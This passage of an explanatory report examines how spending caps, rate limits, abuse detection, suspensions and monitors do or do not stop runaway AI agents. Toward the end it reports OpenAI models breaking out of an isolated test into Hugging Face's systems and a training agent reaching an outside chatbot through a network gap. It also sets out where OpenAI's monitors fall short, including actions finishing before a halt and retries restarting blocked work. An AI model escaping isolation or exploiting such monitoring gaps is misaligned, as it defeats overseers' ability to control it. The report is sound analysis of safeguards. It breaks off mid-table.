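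The engineer says that server logs show OpenAI returning "quota exceeded" errors throughout this period, which does not fit ordinary overshoot. OpenAI may have accepted some requests while refusing others, recorded earlier usage late, or charged for requests it had refused. Charging for refused requests would be a billing fault that a faster cut-off would not fix. The engineer offered the activity file and request numbers as evidence but did not include them in the post, and the only follow-up in the thread is that there was "no news at this time". This is one customer's account, although the quoted support answer is consistent with what both companies say about delays.

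Other customers report exceeding their limits by similarly wide margins, mostly after an attack. In *URGENT*, an OpenAI customer reports that somebody took over the account and sent many simultaneous requests, which cost over $4,000 in a day despite a $700 hard limit. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes an attacker who found a forgotten key and sent more than 60,000 requests. The bill was about 13 times the customer's $1,400 spending cap. An accident with as many parallel calls could exceed a limit in the same way, though probably few accidents reach that volume.

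A limit also depends on the provider's prices being right. After a Google billing bug in April 2026, a user in *Sudden Cost Spike with gemini-3-flash-preview Despite Decreased Usage (April 2026)* (2026) reported a bill of over A$100 despite an A$2 limit.

### How hard limits went and came back

Some of this confusion arose because providers changed what their limits did. In *Project limits not being respected*, a customer with dozens of OpenAI projects noticed that the limits on an overview page had disappeared. The customer set a $1 budget on a test project, spent past it, and received a warning email while the calls continued. According to the customer, OpenAI's support staff then confirmed that project limits now only triggered notifications and that the documentation was wrong.

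In October 2025, ea016 warned other programmers in *Tell HN* that OpenAI had removed hard limits "a few months ago". But a customer in a 2026 thread, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, insisted that the limits had worked until five days earlier, usually stopping a project within minutes of its passing the limit. One of that customer's projects had just reached $1,800 on a $1,000 budget. Another participant replied that no hard limit had worked for about a year.

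Both could be right if OpenAI changed different accounts at different times. Baker (2026), in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, dates the removal to 2026 and the return of hard limits to 22 July. Whatever the dates, customers disagreed for months about whether they had a limit at all. The $1 test was the best evidence in these discussions, and owners can still use it to check whether they have a limit.

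Google, by contrast, added hard limits. PPC Land (2026) reports that Gemini had none before 16 March 2026, when Google introduced the project caps. Caps for whole billing accounts followed in April. Earlier, in August 2025, a pricing error at Google charged developers for images they never generated, and one reported a bill of more than $70,000. Some developers complained that the billing page took up to 48 hours to show accurate usage, so even someone watching closely could have missed a runaway.

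Google Cloud opened spend caps to all customers as a preview in July. Axios' *Google targets AI sticker shock with new tools* (2026) reported that in August Google added monthly project limits to Gemini Enterprise, its product for businesses. These limits temporarily stop an agent's API calls. The Google Cloud caps left preview in November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026).

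Baker, writing for a company that sells subscription management software, counts five controls that large providers introduced or restored between June and August. Most limit monthly spending, but Baker notes that AWS and Anthropic also offer limits on a single session or agent run. A limit on one run is better for stopping a runaway because it can be set at a few dollars even when a company's monthly budget is thousands.

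### Why providers hesitate to stop a customer

A hard stop cuts off service whether the spending comes from a busy day or a looping agent, which gives providers a serious reason to prefer alerts. If a shop's customer-service assistant becomes popular and reaches its monthly limit on the 20th, customers get errors until the month ends or somebody notices. OpenAI warns that hard limits can interrupt "production traffic", meaning live services. AWS explains its minimum by saying that reaching a limit is "a disruptive experience".

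Such outages have hit customers who had money or were willing to pay. On 26 February 2025, OpenAI mistakenly switched some customers from monthly bills to prepaid credit, and for about two hours their requests failed with errors about exceeding a quota. A customer in *Consistent Billing Bug causing Account to be negative* reported that automatic top-ups stopped going through after about $500 in one day, which took the customer's service down. In *URGENT*, a thread on Google's forum, a customer had paid for credit that did not reach the AI Studio balance, and every key stopped working.

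Some customers object to caps in principle. When Google announced its account-wide caps for April 2026, a customer named Donald asked why it could not "just charge us and let us pay". AWS's new limit risks permanent data loss, because AWS deletes a paused project's data if the owner does nothing for 90 days.

The programmer Simon Willison, by contrast, wants every new account to have a hard spending limit that customers can remove through a clearly worded checkbox. In *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, Willison (2026) argues that agents make it much easier to start something that costs money, and that an email alert at midnight does not help a person who is asleep. He expects most businesses and individuals to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000, but cites no survey.

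He is probably right about individuals and small companies. For a large company, the answer depends on what the agent does. An hour's outage of a busy service could cost more than $10,000, while the owner of a coding agent that stops overnight loses a few hours' work. Limits on individual projects remove much of this conflict, because a company can put its unattended agents in one project with a low hard limit and its live service in another with alerts and a much higher limit.

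This arrangement works only if the company sets it up before the accident. OpenAI's hard limits and Google's project caps are optional, so an owner who never considered the risk has only the provider's own cap, which providers raise for established customers. Baker suspects that OpenAI removed and restored its limits to suit its own revenue, but offers no direct evidence. One forum participant suggested instead that late usage data had made a true hard limit difficult to deliver. That difficulty does not seem to have been decisive, since both OpenAI and Google now offer hard limits while openly warning about the delay.

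## When do rate limits stop a loop, and when do they only slow it?

How much an agent spends beyond a spending limit depends on how fast it is spending when it passes the limit. Rate limits cap that speed. They can act within seconds, but they rarely end a run, because the provider refuses only the requests over the rate limit and answers the rest for as long as the agent keeps calling.

### The token bucket

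Anthropic enforces its rate limits with the token bucket algorithm, in which "tokens" are permits, not units of text. The provider adds permits to the bucket at a steady rate, up to a fixed maximum. Each request uses one permit, and the provider refuses any request that arrives when the bucket is empty.

Suppose the bucket holds 10 permits and gains one at the end of every second, a limit of 60 requests a minute. A group of looping agents then sends five requests every second.

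| Second | Permits at the start | Requests answered | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Every later second | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The provider answers 69 of the 300 requests in the first minute and 3,609 of the 18,000 in the first hour. In general, a bucket that holds B permits and gains r per second lets through at most B + rt requests in t seconds. The bucket's size limits the initial burst, and the refill rate sets the pace afterwards, which never falls to zero. An agent that sends one request every two seconds would never empty this bucket, so it could loop for a month without an error.

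Token limits work the same way, except that each request uses one permit per token. Anthropic warns that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one per second, and OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* gives the same warning about OpenAI's limits. A short burst can therefore cause errors even when an account's average use is well below the limit.

### Requests, input and output

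Anthropic sets separate per-minute limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens for each model or group of models. On its lowest standard tier, Start, the limits for Claude Opus 5.5 are 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens. An account that averages more than 100 output tokens per request will reach the output limit before the request limit. Most agents produce more than that at each step, so the token limits usually matter more.

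Even so, a single agent is unlikely to reach these limits. If each call takes five seconds and produces 500 tokens, an agent makes 12 calls and writes 6,000 tokens a minute. It would take about 67 such agents running at once to reach the output limit. Rate limits therefore mainly restrain agents that start many others or send many calls in parallel, and a simple loop can keep running without reaching them.

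The agent in the Mandiant case made at least 250 calls a minute on average. That is a quarter of the 1,000 requests a minute that Anthropic allows on the Start tier for some older models, such as Claude Opus 5, and a sixteenth of the limit for Opus 5.5. A limit of either size would not have stopped the agent unless its calls came in bursts far above the average rate.

Higher tiers generally have higher rate limits. Anthropic customers can ask for an increase once they use at least half their current allowance, according to *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*. OpenAI automatically moves paid accounts to higher tiers as their total credit purchases grow, so an agent that keeps triggering automatic purchases could also increase how fast it can spend.

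### Limits on sudden growth

Anthropic also sets what it calls a ramp limit on how fast an organisation's use of a model can grow. Each minute, the organisation can use as many tokens as it did in its busiest recent minute, plus a step that varies by model. The error message usually includes the size of the step.

Suppose an organisation's recent peak is 100,000 input tokens a minute, and Anthropic's ramp limit lets it add 50,000 each minute. One of its agents starts hundreds of sub-agents, which together try to send 2 million tokens a minute. Anthropic would accept 150,000 tokens in the first minute and 200,000 in the second. The sub-agents would take 38 minutes to reach 2 million tokens a minute, and in that time would send a little over half as many tokens as they could have without the ramp limit.

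Of all the rate limits, this one comes closest to detecting a sudden runaway, because it compares an account's traffic with the account's own past traffic. It does not distinguish calls by purpose, so it would also restrict traffic from a successful product launch. The traffic allowed in one minute raises the limit for the next, so a runaway can keep growing until it reaches the account's ordinary rate limit.

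A ramp limit protects quiet accounts better than busy ones. If a company's live service recently used 1.5 million tokens a minute, an agent that runs away overnight could use that much immediately. Anthropic does not define "the recent past", so it is unclear how long the protection takes to return after a busy period.

Ramp limits do not apply to Anthropic's batch service, which processes large sets of requests later at half price. A single batch can contain 100,000 requests. If a faulty program submits a batch that size to Opus 5.5, with 10,000 input tokens per request, the input alone costs $2,000. A limit on submissions per minute would not help, because the program submits only once. The cap on queued requests is more relevant, but on the Start tier it is 200,000, twice the size of this batch.

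### What caching hides from the input limit

For most models, Anthropic does not count repeated history read from its cache towards an account's input limit or ramp limits. In Anthropic's example, an account with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute that gets 80 per cent of its input from the cache can process 10 million input tokens a minute, because 8 million of them do not count.

The total input an account can process is the limit divided by the share of input that is new. If 95 per cent of input comes from the cache, the same account could process 40 million tokens a minute, and at 99 per cent it could process 200 million. Loops often draw this much of their input from the cache because each request repeats almost everything in the previous one.

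In the earlier example, a run starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 1,000 at each step. Over 100 steps the model processes 5.95 million input tokens, but only 109,000 of them are new. If the cache works perfectly, the whole run uses about 5 per cent of one minute's input allowance for Opus 5.5 on the Start tier.

The provider still charges for the cached tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, $5 if the provider stores them in the cache for five minutes, and $0.20 for reading them back. At those prices, storing the new tokens in the 100-step run costs about $0.55, and reading the old ones costs $1.17. About two-thirds of the input bill therefore comes from tokens that don't count toward the limit, and that share rises to about four-fifths over 200 steps.

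Excluding cached tokens from the input limit makes sense if the aim is to share capacity, since the provider does not have to process the repeated text again, but it makes the limit a poor guide to cost. A loop that misses the cache, for instance because it keeps rewriting the start of its history, loses the discount and also reaches the limit much sooner. With 100,000 tokens in each request, it could make only 20 requests a minute on the Start tier.

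### The most an account can spend in an hour

Multiplying the token limits by the prices gives a rough ceiling on spending. The table shows this ceiling for Opus 5.5, assuming the account uses its full allowance, writes all its new input to the five-minute cache and reads nothing from it.

| | Start | Build | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per minute | 2 million | 5 million | 10 million |
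| Cost of input at $5 per million | $10 | $25 | $50 |
| Output tokens per minute | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Cost of output at $20 per million | $8 | $20 | $40 |
| Spending per hour | $1,080 | $2,700 | $5,400 |
| Monthly cap | $500 | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| Time to reach the cap | 28 minutes | 22 minutes | 37 hours |

The rate limit takes effect first on every tier, but it only holds spending at this speed. The monthly cap stops the agent. At the maximum rate, an agent on Start or Build reaches the cap within half an hour. On Scale, an agent that began looping at that rate on Friday evening could continue until Sunday morning.

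These ceilings also reduce how far spending can exceed the cap. An account on the Start tier that used only Opus 5.5, as the table assumes, could spend no more than $18 a minute, so a ten-minute delay in enforcing the cap would add at most $180, compared with about $8,300 at the Mandiant agent's rate.

The Mandiant agent spent about nine times the Scale tier's $90 a minute. The request limit would not have slowed it, but token limits like these would have slowed it considerably if most of its bill was for model calls and the company had not negotiated higher token limits.

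Reading from the cache raises the maximum an account can spend. If 98 per cent of the input came from the cache, about the same share as in the 100-step run, an account on Start could read 98 million cached tokens a minute. That would add $19.60 a minute and more than double its spending, to about $2,260 an hour. In theory the total could go much higher, because only the request limit restricts cached reads. Opus 5.5 accepts up to a million tokens per request, so 4,000 requests a minute, each reading a nearly full history from the cache, would cost about $800 a minute. An ordinary accident seems unlikely to do this, and Anthropic describes its limits as maximums, not guaranteed capacity.

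An account can also exceed the table's figures by using several models at once, since most have separate limits. Another way is to use the faster version of Opus 5.5, which has its own limits and costs twice as much.

Owners can set a much lower limit themselves by putting an agent in its own workspace. At 40,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens a minute, an agent using Opus 5.5 could spend about 36 cents a minute, or $518 a day, plus the cost of cached reads. Those limits leave enough room for the single agent described earlier, which writes 6,000 tokens a minute, but would quickly slow an agent that tried to start dozens of others.

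### Slow runaways

A loop that costs $3 a minute costs $4,320 a day. Twenty sub-agents could cost this much if each made one call a minute, with 250,000 tokens of cached history, 4,000 new input tokens and 4,000 output tokens. Each call costs 15 cents at Opus 5.5 prices. The next table compares their traffic with the Start tier's limits.

| | Used per minute | Start tier limit | Share of the limit |
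|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20 | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| Input tokens that count | 80,000 | 2 million | 4% |
| Output tokens | 80,000 | 400,000 | 20% |

On Start, the $500 monthly cap would stop these sub-agents after about 2 hours and 50 minutes. On Scale, they could run for a full 31-day month and spend about $134,000 without reaching a rate limit or the monthly cap. Such a loop would cost far more in total than the Mandiant agent did, although it spends less than 1/200 as much per minute.

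A provider could not just lower its limits to catch loops like this, because useful work can use just as much. Pike's *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* describes a start-up that discovered it was spending $10,000 a week, about $1 a minute, on agents that were delivering many improvements. Pike considered this too much and cut it sharply within days. But the agents were doing what their users had asked, and another company, StrongDM, had publicly recommended spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day.

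Tokita reports in *OpenClaw's $1.3 Million OpenAI Bill* that the open-source project OpenClaw ran 100 coding agents at once and used 603 billion tokens over 7.6 million requests in a month. This use was deliberate, but averaged over 30 days it came to about 176 requests and $30 a minute, which is fewer requests per minute than in the Mandiant accident. A request limit low enough to stop the Mandiant agent would have left OpenClaw little room for its busier hours.

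### Session and weekly limits on subscriptions

People who pay a flat fee for a coding agent don't see a bill grow, so they have less reason to notice a slow loop. The provider pays for the extra calls, and it usually caps usage over several hours or days. A long loop can reach that cap even if it runs too slowly to hit a per-minute limit.

Anthropic added weekly limits to its existing five-hour limits in August 2025. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said that some users were running Claude Code "continuously in the background, 24/7", and that one had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage" on a $200-a-month plan. Even $20,000 would be 100 times the monthly fee. Anthropic expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5 per cent of subscribers.

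Anthropic's email to subscribers, which thebestmoshe posted to a programmers' forum as *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, attributed the limits to round-the-clock use, account sharing and the resale of access. It did not mention accidents, but an agent stuck in a loop also runs around the clock, so the limits can catch it incidentally.

How soon a weekly limit stopped a loop depended heavily on the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* reported that most users of the $200 plan could expect 240 to 480 hours of Sonnet 4 a week, and 24 to 40 hours of the larger Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so one agent using Sonnet at a typical user's pace could have looped all week without reaching the weekly limit, though the five-hour limit might have interrupted it. At the same pace, an agent using Opus would have stopped within two days. A tight loop could use up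 the allowance faster, and several agents in parallel would.

One commenter on thebestmoshe's post, benterix, reported using Claude Code almost entirely overnight, checking the results in the morning, and usually finding that the work had gone wrong. For someone who works this way, a five-hour limit restricts how much a bad run can waste before anyone looks at it.

The table shows Anthropic's limits for individual subscribers as of December 2026. Fable is a more expensive line of models than Opus.

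| Plan | Monthly price | Five-hour limit | Weekly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | Yes | Yes |
| Max | $100 | Five times Pro | Five times Pro, with a separate limit for Fable |
| Ultra | $200 | None for verified accounts | Ten times Pro, with a separate limit for Fable |

The Pro and Max entries come from Anthropic's *What is the Pro plan?* and *What is the Max plan?*, and the Ultra multiple comes from *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制*, a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026). The weekly allowance resets at a fixed time assigned to each account. If an agent uses it all on the first day, the subscriber may have to wait six days for the reset. Claude's chat and coding products share the same allowance, so the wait affects both.

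Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified Ultra accounts on 30 October 2026 and left their weekly allowance unchanged, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). An agent on such an account can now use up the week's allowance in a single run. Anthropic verifies accounts automatically, using signals such as payment history, to prevent fraud and abuse. As with the higher API tiers, customers whom Anthropic trusts more have fewer limits to slow or stop an accidental loop.

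Anthropic also changes the size of the allowances. Reece (2026) quotes its announcement that weekly limits in Claude Code would rise permanently by 25 per cent from 14 September. A temporary 50 per cent increase was ending at the same time, so subscribers' limits fell 17 per cent from their August level. A runaway agent on the same plan would therefore have run longer in August than in late September.

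A subscription's session or weekly allowance does not stop a loop if the subscriber has enabled usage credits. Anthropic's *Understanding usage and length limits* explains that work continues on those credits after the allowance runs out. The loop then costs money beyond the subscription, so the subscriber needs a spending limit.

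## Can abuse detection and account suspension stop an agent whose owner means no harm?

Abuse detection mostly examines the content of an agent's requests and the type of account it uses, so it could stop a slow, cheap runaway that never comes near a spending or rate limit, but only if the runaway's traffic resembles something the provider forbids. In early 2026, Google restricted many accounts that ran agents because of how the agents logged in, and no report describes any of those agents as having run away.

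### What a provider can see

All the agent program's messages to the model and all the model's replies pass through the provider's servers. The provider also keeps records about the account.

| What the provider has | What it can show about a runaway | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | The same error coming back many times | Wishes the owner never wrote down, such as a budget |
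| Tool calls | Which action the agent requested, and how often | Whether the owner's program carried it out |
| Tool results | What the program sent back to the model | Any effect the program did not mention |
| Number and size of requests | A sudden jump, or activity around the clock | Whether the cause is a loop or a busy day |
| Payment, location and login records | Signs of fraud or a stolen account | Nearly everything about the agent's task |

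If an agent calls an email tool 500 times, the provider receives 500 requests to send a message and perhaps 500 confirmations, but it cannot tell whether the messages went to real customers or to a test mailbox. If the agent instead writes a script that sends the emails, the provider sees the script once but doesn't see the emails being sent. The provider sees more when a tool runs on its own servers, as web search often does.

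A provider can also compare accounts, which no single customer can do. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to check its released models for users involved in hacking, biological weapons or the illicit copying of models, and for models that have departed from their instructions. Comparing accounts helps to catch a criminal who has opened many of them, but it adds little against a runaway agent, which usually uses only one.

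A provider can also miss a problem that its logs record. The logs might contain the same failed database command 3,000 times, but a classifier that scores each request for dangerous content would flag none of them. To recognise the loop, the provider would have to compare the requests with one another and judge whether the owner wanted the repetition.

### From a flagged request to a closed account

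A provider's mildest response to a flagged request is to refuse it. If the problem continues, it may warn the customer. Anthropic warns API customers when violations across their whole account reach certain thresholds, so one agent's flagged requests count against everyone who shares the account. OpenAI advises customers who get a warning to review their account activity and check that only authorised people have access. An owner who follows that advice might discover a runaway agent even if the accusation of abuse is wrong, but a warning, like a spend alert, has no effect until somebody reads it.

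Stronger measures restrict the account. According to ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Without Notice*, a summary of Anthropic's usage policy, Anthropic can throttle (slow down), suspend or permanently terminate an account, and customers may lose access without notice. OpenAI also uses safety suspensions that restrict access for a set period. If the owner's program keeps retrying during such a suspension, the loop could resume when access returns.

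An agent that sends thousands of requests can collect many false flags even if the classifier rarely errs. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, a person who sends 50 requests a day would get a false flag about every 20 days, while the agent in the Mandiant case, which made 15,000 calls in under an hour, would get about 15 in that time. This calculation treats the errors as independent, but a looping agent's requests are nearly identical, so the classifier may flag almost all of them or none, depending on whether it misreads the repeated text. Whether a runaway agent triggers a warning therefore depends a good deal on the subject of its requests.

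Customers can appeal. At Anthropic, a banned user must log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form, and a member of an organisation on hold can request a review from the screen that lists the organisation. Anthropic currently warns that replies are taking longer than normal. OpenAI emails a link for appeals and offers a separate form to people who can no longer open that email.

About 10.6 per cent of appeals against Anthropic's account bans succeeded in the first half of 2026, up from about 3 per cent in the first half of 2025. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for the 2026 period. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 reversals for the 2025 period.

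These figures are difficult to turn into an error rate because only about one ban in 29 led to an appeal. That is probably in part because many of the accounts were disposable and their owners did not bother to defend them. Some people with a good case may also have given up. The 42,000 reversals are best read as the mistakes that Anthropic accepted, and the true number is probably higher.

Anthropic does not break down its bans by cause, so it is unclear how many, if any, stopped a runaway agent. No provider appears to publish a count of the runaway agents it has stopped.

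### Harmless traffic that looks like an attack

A stolen API key and a looping agent can produce much the same pattern, a sudden jump in requests from an established account. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes criminals who hijack and resell companies' access to AI models. One made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. That is at least 1,040 calls and roughly $2,000 a minute, about four times the Mandiant agent's call rate and more than twice its rate of spending.

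If providers quickly suspended accounts for high volume alone, this attack would probably have ended much sooner. The resale service had several outages, but Markovic attributes them to victims who probably discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys. An owner has little reason to expect a provider to react faster to a smaller, accidental surge. Still, this is one case, and attacks that providers stop within minutes don't lead to million-dollar bills or get much news coverage.

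The content of a runaway agent's requests can also look hostile. An agent that cannot connect to a server might try every address on the company's network, as an attacker looking for a way in would. One that is locked out of a database might try one password after another. If an agent misunderstands "contact our customers" and writes to thousands of people repeatedly, its messages resemble spam. OpenAI's check for traffic that looks like hacking has a fair chance of catching the first two agents.

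Most loops are less alarming than this. The Mandiant agent was trying to correct an accounting record, and there was no obvious reason for a content check to flag it. The same is probably true of many of the retry loops in Khan's catalogue. Abuse detection is therefore more likely to stop an agent that is attempting something alarming than one that is only wasting money.

### The OpenClaw restrictions of February 2026

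The best-documented restrictions on people running agents involved OpenClaw and Antigravity, Google's coding platform. Some people who paid Google a flat monthly fee used their Antigravity login to connect OpenClaw to Gemini models. They connected it with an OAuth token, which lets a program use a person's account on another service.

From about 12 to 14 February, many of these users began to get "permission denied" errors, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Some of them paid for Google's $250-a-month plan. Google told them in a notice that it had disabled the service for a violation of its terms. Users said they got no warning email or grace period and had no obvious way to appeal.

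VentureBeat reported that Google called this "malicious" use. Google said people were drawing large numbers of Gemini tokens through outside tools, which overloaded the system for other Antigravity customers. A few of these users could have had a looping agent without knowing it. But Google's rule concerned the login, so an agent doing useful work through OpenClaw broke the rule, while one looping inside Antigravity did not.

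The OECD's *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident database, records that the restrictions also locked some people out of their wider Google accounts. The blogger DeepakNess (2026) gives a second-hand report from one such person, who had connected Gmail to OpenClaw but had not used Antigravity. The reason for that ban is unclear.

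Appeals went badly at first. *DevTools Summary*, by Engineer's Codex, describes automated rejection emails and a developer whose new Google account was restricted immediately. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a subscriber waited three weeks before Google replied that it could not restore access.

On 27 February Google announced that it was restoring access for everyone it had restricted for using outside tools. PiunikaWeb reports that Google kept the ban on such tools and named OpenClaw, OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code as examples. Google also promised clear steps for restoring accounts in future.

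| Who lost access | What the user had done | Had the agent run away? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers | Used an Antigravity login in OpenClaw or a similar tool | No report of it; Google said they broke its terms | Google announced on 27 February that it would restore them |
| The subscriber who waited three weeks | The same, with OpenClaw | No report of it; Google treated it as a breach of terms | Google refused; it is unclear whether the general restoration later applied |
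| The Gmail user | Connected Gmail to OpenClaw, without Antigravity | No report of it; the rule broken is unclear | No outcome reported |
| The developer with two copies of Claude, described earlier | Passed error messages between them by hand | No | Refund from Anthropic, without a reason |

Anthropic dealt with the same practice mainly by changing its terms. Engineer's Codex reports that Anthropic explicitly stated that logins from its Free, Pro and Max plans could be used only in Claude Code and on Claude's website. By that account, Anthropic had technically forbidden other uses since February 2024 but did not enforce the rule until the costs became a problem. OpenCode then removed support for Claude subscriptions.

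These rules protect the provider from high costs more than they protect the owner. Google advised people who wanted to use another coding agent to switch to an API key, and API customers normally pay for every token. The user would then pay for a runaway agent, whereas Google had paid under the flat fee. The engineer whose prepaid OpenAI account went into debt was running OpenClaw through an API key.

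### How well suspension works as a safety control

Suspension has some advantages over the other controls. It works while the owner is asleep, and it covers every agent and sub-agent on the account, including any the owner has forgotten. A permanent suspension also lasts until a person appeals and presumably looks into what happened, whereas an agent can wait out a rate limit, a temporary suspension or a monthly spending limit.

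Suspension stops everything on the account, which is also its main drawback. A company running a looping agent and a busy customer service system on the same account would lose both, and the customer service might be worth far more than the wasted tokens. In the wider Google restrictions, people may have lost their email along with their agent, which could make it hard to read the provider's explanation or any message from the agent's other victims.

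Runaway agents are also probably rare compared with legitimate heavy use, so suspending accounts for high volume is hard to justify. Suppose a provider has a million active accounts, 100 of which have a runaway agent on a given day. Its check catches 90 per cent of the runaways and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the other accounts. These numbers are invented, and they assume a more accurate check than a provider is likely to have.

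| | Accounts | Suspended |
|---|---|---|
| With a runaway | 100 | 90 |
| Without a runaway | 999,900 | About 1,000 |

More than nine in ten of the suspended accounts would belong to people whose agents were working properly. A provider could tolerate that many false alarms from a rate limit, because each one delays a customer by only a few seconds. A false suspension could last days, or three weeks in the forum user's case. Providers therefore have good reason to wait for stronger evidence before suspending anyone, but a runaway agent can spend a great deal in the meantime.

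So suspension seems useful as a last resort but a poor safeguard to plan around, because an owner cannot choose the threshold that triggers it, test it safely, or know whether it would happen at all.

### Stops designed for agents

OpenAI now runs a check meant for agents acting outside their owners' wishes. *Misalignment monitoring* describes how the company can stop a conversation when an agent's behaviour raises concern. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it greatly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking, and it explicitly covered both deliberate misuse and harmful actions the model takes by itself.

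According to Notebookcheck, ChatGPT and Codex users review the flagged action before the task continues, while in the API the task stops. OpenAI tells users that a pause does not necessarily mean the agent made a mistake. It advises them to compare the findings with what they asked for, and to leave the task stopped if they cannot tell whether it is safe to continue. If the task can be continued and the user allows it, monitoring stays on.

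Pausing a single conversation is a better response to accidents than suspending the account. The rest of the account can keep working, and someone who knows the task decides what to do next. OpenAI concedes that the safeguards cause more friction than it wants, but a mistaken pause is much easier to correct than a mistaken ban.

However, the monitoring runs alongside the agent and does not approve each action in advance, so an action may be complete before the monitor stops the request. Stopping the request does not undo the action. The API also has no general way to resume a stopped conversation. OpenAI tells developers to send no further actions for that conversation, keep the relevant records and show the error to the person responsible.

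It also warns them not to retry the blocked workflow automatically. If the surrounding code restarts every failed task anyway, the agent may begin again in a new conversation. The provider's stop therefore relies partly on code that the owner wrote, which may be what caused the runaway. Given the alert categories described earlier, a loop that only costs money may not trigger the monitor.

OpenAI has a stronger way to stop its own research jobs. It published *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026, after its models broke out of an isolated test in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job that runs a model and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

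The halt takes effect where OpenAI runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. 日本時事新聞 reports that temporarily stored permission checks cause the 35-second delay, and that OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room fails, research models stop producing output. A provider, by contrast, tends to keep answering requests past a customer's spending limit when billing data arrive late.

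At the Mandiant agent's rate of $833 a minute, 35 seconds would cost about $490, compared with about $8,300 for a ten-minute billing delay. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic rule decides to stop the job. On 20 September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in its network isolation. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the work. At $833 a minute, those two and a half hours would have cost about $125,000.

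OpenAI has since removed part of this delay. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that if a research model reaches the internet, the system now automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. The system can do this because OpenAI bars models in training from live internet access, so any connection is a clear breach. OpenAI rarely has such a clear rule for a customer's agent, which may have good reasons to go online, send 500 emails or work all night.

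Control Room covers OpenAI's own research jobs, not its customers' agents. The closest thing a customer can do is revoke the agent's API key, as the victims of the stolen keys probably did, but the customer has to be awake and know that something is wrong.

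## What happens after a limit is reached, and which accidents never reach one?

When a provider refuses a request, the error first reaches ordinary code in the agent program rather than the model. That code may retry the request, wait for hours, stop, or send the work to another account or model. So a limit ends a runaway only if the code responds to the refusal by stopping.

### Retrying, waiting and stopping

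Most programs that reach a limit first retry the request. Anthropic's official code library retries rate-limit and server errors twice by default, according to *Claude API errors*. Claude Code retries temporary failures up to 10 times, waiting longer each time. OpenClaw's *Model failover* describes up to 10 attempts after a rate limit, with pauses of at most 30 seconds unless the provider specifies a longer wait. If the pauses start at one second and double up to that maximum, the nine pauses between attempts total about two and a half minutes.

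A program usually retries refused requests for long enough to outlast a per-minute rate limit, so a looping agent carries on. A monthly spending limit lasts much longer, so the program eventually gives up and reports an error, but other software may then restart it. If a scheduler restarts the job every five minutes and each run makes 10 attempts, the provider refuses 2,880 requests a day. Refused requests normally cost nothing, but when the limit resets on the first of the month, an attempt succeeds and the loop starts again, which would not happen if the agent had stayed down after crashing.

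Claude Code can hold an interrupted task open until a subscription's session limit resets, and then continue. Anthropic (2026) added a checkbox for similar behavior to its desktop app in August, for the session limit but not the weekly one. This is convenient when a long job runs out of allowance at midnight, but it also means a loop that uses up a five-hour allowance in one hour could run for about five hours a day until it reached the weekly limit.

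Stopping an agent can also cause damage. Suppose an agent pays invoices and marks each one as paid after sending the money. If the provider refuses a request between those two steps, the invoice still looks unpaid, and the next run may pay it again. Claude Code guards against a related problem when a connection or server fails after the model has completed a tool call. It keeps the completed part and continues from there instead of resending the request, because Anthropic warns that resending could run the same tool call twice.

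A sub-agent that reaches a limit stops before finishing its task. Older versions of Claude Code returned the error text to the main agent as if it were the sub-agent's result. The main agent could have mistaken the error for a finding or delegated the same work again. Newer versions report the failure as an error or mark any partial text as incomplete.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, propose reserving part of an agent's budget so that it can still write a handoff note after a hard stop. With a $10 budget and $1 reserved, for example, the agent would stop working at $9 and use the remaining money to write a note on what it had finished. A provider's hard limit leaves no such reserve, because it blocks every request, including the one for the note.

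The owner's program has to enforce this kind of budget. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that their loops end, but they only tested the spending ceiling. When they checked their own work, they found six cases where they had declared a bound but did not enforce it anywhere.

### Telling a temporary error from a spending stop

A well-written program would wait after a rate-limit error and alert a person after a spending stop. The providers supply enough information to tell the two apart, but the program has to read more than the status code. The table combines Anthropic's codes with those in OpenAI's *Error codes*.

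| Reason for the refusal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Does retrying soon help? |
|---|---|---|---|
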